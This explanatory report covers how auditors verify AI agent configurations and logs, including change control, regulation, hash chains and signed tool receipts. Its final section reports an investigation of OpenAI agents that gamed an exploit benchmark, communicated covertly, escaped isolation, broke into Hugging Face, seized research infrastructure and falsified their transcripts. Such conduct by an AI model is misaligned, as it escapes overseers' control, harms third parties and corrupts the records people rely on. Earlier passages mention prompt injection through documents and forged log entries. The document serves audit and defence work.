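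Only the memory varied, so Hagar could attribute these changes to it, but the experiment tested only Pi with a short system prompt, one brief memory and five questions. Hagar warns that the findings may not apply to commercial products, which have their own harnesses and build up memories over many conversations. Outsiders usually can't see or fully control how those products choose and insert memories.

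The insurer is in a better position because it controls its own harness, and only the model is closed to it. TRACE partly addresses the problem of a closed model by running trials in random order, so that an unannounced change by the provider is unlikely to affect one condition more than another.

Testing one change at a time can still miss a fault that appears only when two changes are combined. Suppose version 12 of the search tool's description no longer mentions a year filter, and prompt 41 requires the agent to cite a clause in every rejection. The share of rejections that cite the wrong year's terms might be as follows.

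| | Search tool, version 11 | Search tool, version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 40 | 1% | 1% |
| Prompt 41 | 1% | 9% |

Testing each change alone, starting from prompt 40 and version 11, will find nothing wrong with either change, so the insurer has to test the combination it will release. If the combination is worse, the insurer can undo one change at a time to see which ones matter.

### The Claude Code regressions

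Anthropic found one of its Claude Code problems in this way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the model weights stayed the same throughout. The dates in Anthropic's account show what a user of Opus 4.6 with default settings was running.

| Period in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Bug that cleared earlier reasoning | Length limits in the prompt |
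|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | High | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | High | No | Yes |

Three changes and their reversals gave this user five different configurations in under seven weeks. Two users comparing their experiences in early April could easily have disagreed about what was wrong, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

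Anthropic had tested all this, but the bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. In several weeks of internal testing, the length limits didn't lower scores on the chosen evaluations. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one by one. On one of those evaluations, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored lower with the length limits in place.

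The result for both models mattered because Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the new prompt. A customer who switched models that day and got worse code would naturally have blamed the model.

Anthropic plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work, it will add a waiting period and a gradual release. It also wants more staff to use the exact public build. Many previously used a version for testing new features, so their experience partly reflected a different configuration.

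### Tools and memories that other people change

An outside company can change how the insurer's agent behaves without changing anything on the insurer's computers. If the agent uses a remote tool, the tool's owner writes the description that the model reads. Hagar cites experiments in which longer or more positive descriptions made agents choose a tool more often. The owner could therefore alter the agent's choices by editing the description, even if the tool itself still worked the same way.

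The harness can guard against this by storing a hash of each definition that a person has approved. Each time it fetches the list of tools, it compares the new hashes with the stored ones. If a definition has changed, the harness disables the tool until someone has read the new text and run the relevant tests. Using the old definition in the meantime is risky because the server may no longer accept the old arguments.

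This check can't detect a change to a tool's code if the tool's definition stays the same. To detect that, the insurer could send the tool a few requests with known answers every day, and use its contract to require notice of changes.

The agent or its users may add to its memory at any time, so a reviewer can't approve every note in advance. The insurer can instead restrict what kinds of notes the agent may store, log each addition and deletion, and include typical notes in its tests.

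### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it helps an auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Test results keep applying to the same configuration | Delays security fixes; works only until the provider retires the model |
| Component inventory | Lists the parts, versions and suppliers in a release | Doesn't show what a given run loaded |
| Approval of new tool definitions | Gives each definition a reviewer and a date | Misses new code behind the same definition |
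| Re-testing after a change | Provides evidence about the new configuration | Costs time; misses faults the test cases don't trigger |
| Staged release | Limits how many customers a fault can reach | Rare faults may not appear in a small group |
| Findings that expire | Keeps people from relying on old results | Somebody must choose sensible limits |

Component inventories come from ordinary software, where companies call them software bills of materials. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both have been extended to AI models and datasets, and both can include hashes of components. If someone discovers a flaw in a shared library, the insurer can search the inventories for every release that contained it. To find the affected customers, the insurer also needs each run's log to include the combined identifier, and that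 identifier must link to the inventory.

A finding that expires should state both an expiry date and the changes that would end it sooner. The insurer could have written that its 94% result applied to configuration 5e27 until 2 May, or until the model, prompt, tools or document index changed. The result would have lapsed on 24 February. The claims manager could still have waived a new test, but the log would have shown that the agent was running without a valid result, instead of showing a result of 94%.

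### How much to test after each change

The insurer's full test uses 600 claims, and the agent disagreed with the adjusters on 36 of them. If an expert needs 20 minutes to decide who was right in each case, reviewing the disagreements from one test takes 12 hours. Doing this after each of the 178 changes would take 2,136 hours, more than most people work in a year.

Much of that work is unnecessary. If the insurer keeps results for each claim, reviewers only need to check the claims where the agent's answer changed since the previous test. With six such claims per test, the total falls to 356 hours.

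Smaller tests save more but often miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of claims, a random sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup> = 45% chance of containing at least one affected claim. For 600 claims, the chance is 99.8%. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a decline, 178 tests a year will produce about nine false alarms, so the insurer needs a rule for repeating a test before blocking a release.

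The best compromise is probably to match the test to the change. A new model, or a prompt change that touches the grounds for rejection, should trigger the full test. A new tool definition should trigger every case that uses the tool. Changing the colours on the adjuster's screen needs no test of the model, but hiding the year of a clause there would need a test with adjusters. The person who wants to release the change shouldn't be the only one to decide which category it belongs in. In February the claims manager decided that "only the wording changed", but changing the wording can change how a language model behaves.

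The test set also needs to cover unusual conditions. If the search tool never times out during a test, even 10,000 ordinary claims won't reveal that the agent drops the year when a search times out. Similarly, tests missed the Claude Code bug because few of them leave a session idle for an hour.

Staged release helps with faults that nobody thought to test for, but it is hard to combine with frequent changes. If a new configuration first handles 5% of claims, it gets about 14 a day, or 96 in a week. With a change every two days, three or four changes would be in their trial week at any time, and different customers would get different combinations of them. The insurer could bundle its changes into one release a week, which would cut the number of configurations from 179 to about 53. If something went wrong, any of the three or four changes in a bundle could be the cause, but undoing them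 one by one is much easier than auditing 179 configurations.

### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning carries little risk in a laboratory. Hagar's agents used two tools that read saved files and had no access to the network. Pinning is riskier for a claims agent, which reads documents from strangers, any of whom might hide instructions in a PDF. If version 3.8 of the harness has a flaw that lets such instructions trigger a tool call, customers remain exposed while version 3.9 is being tested.

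US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan to find and address security vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). These manufacturers can't defend an unpatched flaw by saying that their last audit covered the old version.

The insurer should ask its supplier for a version 3.8.1 that contains only the fix, since a small change is easier to test than a whole new release and most of the other 178 changes can wait. If there isn't one, a sensible rule is to install an urgent fix after a short test, run the full test within a few days, and mark all runs in between. Waiting for the full test would be a mistake if attackers are already using the flaw. Until that test is finished, the insurer can also limit what the agent may do, for instance by having a second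 adjuster check every rejection.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. This rule would cover an agent that priced health insurance in 2028, but not the household claims agent. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned" in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

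A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If the insurer bought the pricing agent from another company and then substantially modified it, the insurer would become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. The definition itself is narrower, because it requires that compliance is affected. A provider could hardly ever replace its language model without a new assessment under the recital's wording, but under the definition it could first test the new model and show that nothing important had changed.

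The think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) in a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. In one of the paper's cases, a supplier replaces the model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. How CERRE treats this change depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. In another case, the personnel department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE says a system's risks can also change when it gets new external tools, when human oversight changes, or when a revised system prompt unlocks new capabilities.

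CERRE's hardest case is a hospital with four connected AI systems. The supplier of the first recalibrates its risk scores in an update it planned and declared in advance. The scores improve for elderly patients, but two of the other systems now receive inputs outside the range their makers validated them on. The system that warns nurses when patients are getting worse may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it, and none of the four has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. An agent that depends on other companies' tools has the same problem.

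A long series of small changes is also difficult because the definition covers "a change", and each of the insurer's 24 prompt edits might be too minor to qualify even if the last prompt has little in common with the first. An auditor should therefore compare the current configuration with the one the provider originally assessed, as well as with last week's.

A manufacturer that needs a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which CERRE cites. The guide also lets software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, which should cover many security fixes. CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't qualify. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

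### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get a range of changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Its normal system assesses a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes, which suits hardware such as an artificial hip better than software. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The December 2024 edition divided the methods into managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates.

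A similar plan for the claims agent might contain these entries.

| Planned change | Limits | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Newer snapshot from the same provider | Same tools and same kinds of claim | At least 93% agreement on 600 claims; no rise in wrong-year citations |
| Prompt wording | No new grounds for rejection | Same thresholds; review of every changed decision |
| Search tool | Still searches only the insurer's own terms | All search cases pass, including timeouts |
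| Security fix to the harness | No new permissions for the agent | Short test before release; full test within five days |

Letting the agent send rejection letters without an adjuster would fall outside this plan and need a separate approval. International regulators take a similar view of medical software. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that, under their August document, planned changes must stay within the software's original intended use. The regulators also stress version control and note that revising the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation.

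Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, but couldn't identify why so few companies used them (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The FDA appears to have authorised no device based on generative AI by June 2026, so its experience comes from products such as image-reading software, whose makers generally control their own models. The insurer can fix its test in advance, but it would have to plan for a new snapshot from another company without knowing what that company will change.

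The AI Act leaves room for something similar, since changes that the provider foresaw in the original assessment are not substantial modifications. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. The FDA reviews the plan and can reject one that is too vague. For most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including health-insurance pricing, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it would approve its own plan. An auditor should check that the plan has measurable limits and that the provider wrote it before making the change. A file date is poor evidence of when the plan was written, because anyone with access to the file can alter the date.

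## How can an auditor know that the records are complete and unaltered?

The insurer writes, stores and hands over almost every record in the claims case, so the auditor depends on the company she is auditing. Its records can mislead her in four ways.

| Failure | Example from the claims case | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed an entry later | The search result now gives clause 7.3 of the 2025 terms | A hash chain whose latest hash an outsider holds |
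| Someone deleted an entry | The prompt change of 24 February is gone | The same |
| Nobody recorded the event | The harness sent a second letter without logging it | Another party's log of the same events |
| The entry was false when written | The log contains an approval that the adjuster never gave | Another party's log, if that party saw the event |

Cryptography is good at exposing changes and deletions made after an entry was recorded, and it takes little computation. It can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start, because there is no correct earlier version to compare with. To detect those, the auditor needs a second record that somebody else wrote.

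### A hash chain on three entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, entry<sub>i</sub>).

Here are three entries from the trace of 9 March, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters. The last column gives the hashes a checker would compute if someone later changed "2024" to "2025" in the second entry.

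| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:05, fetch policy: 2025 terms | 0000 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 10:14:11, search: clause 7.3, 2024 terms | 3fa1 | b70c | 52e8 |
| 10:14:19, propose rejection, citing clause 7.3 | b70c | 91d4 | 0c6f |

The stored hash of the second entry is b70c, but the checker computes 52e8, so the check fails there. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third entry refers to b70c but the entry now before it has the hash 3fa1.

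The end of the chain is weaker because no later entry refers to the last one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed the changes at every position except the final entry.

### Why an outsider should hold the latest hash

The insurer controls the file, so it could recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards, and the new chain would pass every check. The latest hash would change from 91d4 to 0c6f, but the auditor would notice only if she or another outsider had received the original value. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls agents' permissions from a separate machine, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to locked storage or a public log. The storage must also be outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains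 that the auditor must still trust the operator if the operator keeps the log within its own systems.

Giving a hash to an outside party, known as anchoring, also reliably dates the record. If the insurer had sent the hash of its change-control plan to a timestamping service in January, it could prove that the plan existed before the February prompt change.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared several places to store a hash. A timestamping service or a public log is simple and cheap if both sides agree in advance to trust it. For companies without such an agreement, they propose a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the insurer logs ten events for each of its 100,000 claims a year, it would pay about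 $23 a year on the cheaper network. Recording each event took about 48 microseconds. But the insurer and its auditor know each other, so emailing the latest hash to the auditor every night would work almost as well.

Anchoring a log protects only the entries it already contains. With a nightly deposit, somebody could still alter a 10:14 entry that afternoon, before the deposit. If an intruder takes over the computer, auditors can still check the entries anchored earlier, but new ones may be false. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this limit in 1999 in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, an early source of the hash-chain methods that agent logs now use.

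A hash chain can allow personal data to be deleted. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents, so an operator can erase old contents and still verify the chain. The erasure gets its own entry.

### Proving one entry among a million

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor may need something from every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries a, b, c and d,

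root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d))).

To prove that b is in the tree, the insurer gives the auditor b, H(a) and H(H(c), H(d)). The auditor hashes b, hashes H(a) together with the result, then hashes that together with H(H(c), H(d)) and checks that the final value equals the root she already holds. The proof takes two hashes for four entries and three for eight, because each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

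The customer's lawyer could use such a proof to check that the search result of 10:14:11 was in the log when the insurer lodged the root. The lawyer would not need to see any other customer's claim.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 paper by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, showed how logs built on such trees could give short proofs. Certificate Transparency, a 2013 internet specification, applied the idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificates go into public logs that anyone can check, so a website's owner can find out if somebody has issued a certificate in the site's name.

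Public roots also help detect an operator that keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people, even if each version is consistent by itself. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the chain nor the tree exposed a second version at any of ten positions, but comparing against the anchored roots exposed all ten.

A proof of inclusion shows that a record is in the log, but not what else the log contains. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the example of a log operator that returns ten records when twenty match the request. All ten pass every check, and the person asking has no way to know about the other ten. To rule this out, she can download the whole log, query several independent logs, or use a log that returns a signed statement that its answer is exhaustive.

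### What halo-record can and cannot prove

Brian Kuan's open-source Python package halo-record logs what AI agents do, adding a line to a hash-chained file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. PyPI's *halo-record* documents how the hashes are calculated, and anyone can repeat the calculation without a secret key. The records contain only hashes and redacted summaries of inputs, so the insurer would have to store the text of clause 7.3 separately.

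An outside witness can hold two values, the number of records and the latest hash. If the insurer later deletes the records of a bad day and rebuilds the chain, the new chain won't match those values. This check, which the documentation calls a completeness check, covers only records that were in the chain when the witness received the values. It can't detect a letter that the software never recorded, because the witness's count doesn't include that letter either.

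*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reported in August that the users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need one. Companies do need some outside party, but it doesn't have to be his service.

### Matching two logs

An auditor can look for unrecorded events by comparing the agent's log with the log of a service the agent uses. For example, if an outside printing company sends the insurer's letters and logs each one, the auditor can look for letters that appear in the company's log but not in the agent's.

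| Letter | Agent's log | Printing company's log | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 701 | 10:31:48, text hash 4c1e | 10:31:49, text hash 4c1e | The records agree |
| 702 | 11:05:20, text hash 88d0 | 11:05:21, text hash 2b7f | The text differs, so one record is wrong or the text changed on the way |
| 703 | No entry | 13:42:10, text hash e915 | A letter went out that the agent's log lacks |
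| 704 | 15:10:02, text hash 70ba | No entry | The letter may never have gone out |

The auditor has to compare the records in both directions. If she started only from the agent's log, she would find the problems with letters 702 and 704 but would not learn that letter 703 existed. Financial auditors make the same distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the record includes every event).

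Letter 703 doesn't yet prove that the agent did anything wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent's signed log contains three emails but the mail server's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a channel that wasn't logged, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the verdict on the fourth email undecided until another record identifies the sender.

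Zhao also proves that signatures cannot replace the second log. Suppose the agent's log contains letters a and b, both with valid approvals. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent letter c without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its signatures are the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else can't tell whether every letter had an approval. With an independent record that includes c, the auditor can tell the two cases apart.

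The proof assumes that the second party keeps accurate records and is outside the agent's control. Those records help only with actions that have to go through that party. If the agent can also send email, the printing company's records can't show that the agent contacted nobody else.

Refuting a statement takes much less evidence than supporting it. One rejection letter with no logged approval contradicts "a person approves every rejection", provided the approval log is complete for that period. To support the statement, the auditor needs evidence that she has seen every rejection and an approval for each. An independent system, such as the one that checks the adjuster's login, also needs to record the approvals, and each record should include the hash of the exact letter. Even then, the records don't show that the adjuster understood the letter.

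### Tests on coding agents

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it produce 28 false records, half of which left out a reply from the model and half of which included a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

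Careful reading helped only a little in detecting alterations. A language model flagged 49% of the records that contained one alteration and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

The researchers also kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other, using rules they had set before the runs. This detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When a language model that knew the rules tried to get invented entries past the original check, the check missed 35 of 100. A corrected version caught all 50 in the second round.

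The operator could in principle rewrite the ledger too, but the model's provider had its own copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger exactly. The insurer's auditor could make the same comparison only if somebody had requested the provider's copies in time. Under a 30-day retention policy, the provider would have deleted them by mid-April.

These experiments covered coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to insurance claims. But the comparison requires no special knowledge of programming, and it is fairly easy to set up because the claims agent has only four tools.

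### Who should sign a tool record

The key that signs a tool record should be inaccessible to anyone or anything that might misreport the event. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness runs each tool and signs a receipt containing hashes of the input and output. The model never has access to the key, so it can't supply a valid receipt for a tool call that didn't happen. This helps against invented results, but not if the harness or its operator is at fault. The design also uses the same secret key to make and check signatures, so an outside auditor who could check a receipt could also make one.

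Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call should sign a receipt for it, using a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. In the claims case, the printing company would sign a receipt containing the time, the result and a hash of the letter. It would encrypt the details for the agent's owner and publish the receipt in a public log. A fault in the insurer's systems couldn't produce a false receipt. If the insurer ran the letter service itself, a different team should hold the key on a different machine, which is weaker but still worthwhile.

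In Figuera's tests, each receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to make and took up 467 bytes. Adoption is a greater difficulty because services have little reason to provide receipts, and according to Figuera, none had adopted them as of May 2026. A service that colludes with the operator can also sign a false receipt, and an agent that never calls a participating service produces no receipts.

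Signing keys can leak. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, recommends running the signing software in a separate trust domain and treating everything accepted since a leak as unverified. Figuera's design dates each receipt by when the public log received it, because someone with a stolen key can put any date on the receipt itself.

A valid signature doesn't make the contents correct. If the document search had signed its result on 9 March, the auditor would have strong evidence of what the search returned, but the clause would still be from the wrong year.

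### Secure hardware, proofs and statistical checks

An auditor may want stronger evidence of the computation itself. The available methods prove different things.

| Method | Which model answered? | Is the evaluation result genuine? | Did the tool call happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes, if the whole test ran inside | No, unless the tool gateway also runs inside |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Yes | Covers the model's answers; scoring needs its own proof | No |
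| TOPLOC | Strong evidence | Can check saved answers, not the scoring | No |
| DiFR | Strong evidence | Can check saved answers, not the scoring | No |

Secure hardware here means a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose encrypted memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can sign an attestation, a statement containing hashes of the software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for evaluations:

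1. The auditor sends in the test code and questions, and the provider sends in the model, all encrypted. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
3. When a customer uses the model later, the hardware checks its hash against the published one and can link each answer to the test result.

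This would let the auditor of a private test confirm that a published score came from a particular run. However, the protocol allows a provider to test a quantised copy and serve the full model, in which case the score applies only to the copy.

Running a small Llama model in the secure environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on ordinary processors and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. It produced about two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with similar protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker (Amazon in this prototype), and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware.

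A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and then proves mathematically that these weights produced a given result. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor can check this without seeing the weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A model makes about one pass per token, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. Newer systems may be faster, but on those figures such proofs are too slow for routine claims.

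The statistical methods need far less computation, but the auditor must have the weights and run the model herself. With TOPLOC, the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates text. The auditor then runs the finished text through her copy of the model in one pass and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) needed only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in their tests the method always detected a different model, prompt or numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues found it less reliable at detecting small changes such as quantisation. They also point out that a match shows the text is consistent with the internal values, but not that the model's normal sampling produced the text.

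*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to train a model with the help of computers that its organisers didn't control. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and the checkers could save more time by testing random samples.

DiFR also checks which tokens the model chose. If the auditor knows the random seed, she can work out which token the model should have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens normally match, and rounding explains most of the rest. Larger or more frequent mismatches suggest a different model or setting. With 300 tokens, the test distinguished 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly, so one long answer can be enough, whereas sampling tests of a model's identity need a batch of answers. Differences between types of GPU make smaller changes harder to detect.

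The insurer's auditor could not use either method herself, because the provider keeps its weights private. The provider could run the check for her or give her supervised access, if it had kept the exact text and the seed.

### Complete logs first?

Most organisations have more basic problems than forged entries. If the insurer's log identifies the model only as "latest", the auditor can't tell which model ran, even if a hash chain shows that the entry is unaltered. In 19 of 28 runs by Dai and colleagues, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records, although nobody had tampered with the harness. Better fields also help without any cryptography. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched plain logs for a particular safety check, only one of the 79 matches was correct. When they searched structured fields, they found only the correct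 match.

Evidence is worth little in a dispute if its owner could have changed it unnoticed, so Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation for the other parts of an audit. The simplest protection, a hash chain, takes almost no resources, but it must be in place from the start. If the insurer starts one in November, it can show that the March entries haven't changed since November, but not that they are the entries the harness wrote in March.

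The objection holds for secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, which an insurer with missing fields should leave for later. It is much weaker for outside logs, which also help to find the gaps. Dai and colleagues discovered SWE-agent's missing tool calls only because they had kept a second record. The insurer should start by logging the full tool results and approvals and arranging for the printing company to keep its own log. Meanwhile, it can begin sending the auditor a nightly hash, even with some fields still missing.

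## What have the records shown in a real investigation?

The claims case is invented, and its agent has only four tools. In August 2026, three outside researchers published an investigation of about 1,300 real agent runs, a much harder test of what investigators can establish from such records.

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, they began leaving each other messages on an internal server, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this the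 next day.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI gave the three investigators, what they could check and what they had to take on trust. Two of them came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, the prompts, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. Their review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's own investigation. The period also ended before 19 July, when agents took control of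 parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but could ask for more data and question the company's researchers. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information. For example, it limited the published report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

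### The first set of transcripts

On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team also had a copy of the agents' message board, which it used to check how much of the attack the transcripts covered.

The team drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three among the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that roughly 30% could be traced to the transcripts.

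So about 70% of the attack activity was missing from the first set, even though OpenAI had selected it to show the attack. The team needed a second record, the board, to discover this, because reading the 285 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have revealed it.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched both models' ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for any mention of the board and supplied all 1,196 that matched. With the earlier set, the investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts. From the larger set they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was an agent's name. They had taken it for a phase of some project.

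The board had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. When reassembled, the entries came to a little over 70,000 messages and files. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but lacked the timestamps that an ordinary trace records for every action. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them with the time and computing power available. Hundreds of agents were acting at once, so without timestamps it was hard to tell which agents had influenced which others.

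Wijk and colleagues rebuilt the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw time *t<sub>a</sub>* at step *a* and time *t<sub>b</sub>* at step *b*, they estimated the time of a step *i* in between as

*t<sub>i</sub>* = *t<sub>a</sub>* + (*t<sub>b</sub>* − *t<sub>a</sub>*) × (*i* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140. The estimate for step 110 is 10:05, which assumes that every step takes equally long. If the first of the 40 steps took 15 minutes and the remaining five minutes were split evenly among the rest, step 110 happened at about 10:16.

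To test the method, the team hid each known time in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The transcript already contained times for ten of these, which were correct to within seconds. The estimates for the other ten were correct to within a few minutes.

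The estimates are accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but they can't reliably show which of two agents had an idea first if both posted it a minute apart. Twenty exact times are also a small sample, and they came from the company under investigation.

### What was still missing

The team repeated the message test on the larger set. Of 100 random messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action. They couldn't determine who wrote the last one.

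Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. These estimates are less certain than they sound because they come from a sample of 100. The 95% interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure, and about 86% to 97% for the second.

Most of the gaps were inside transcripts. Agents sometimes lost recent work when their software environment reset, and the record of that work disappeared too. One agent later noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some messages under its own name. Other transcripts seem to stop too early. In the sample, one message appeared about three and a half hours after its apparent author's transcript had ended.

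The test could also have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board. The test started from messages on the board, and OpenAI had chosen the 1,196 transcripts because they mentioned the board. Agents also communicated in other places, though the team believes this was a small minority of the traffic.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

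The team thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator access to the server that held it. The team had no transcripts from the 19th, so it couldn't check. A hash of the board given to an outsider on 13 July would have let the team check whether anything posted by then had been altered.

### AI agents as analysts

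Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at a million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

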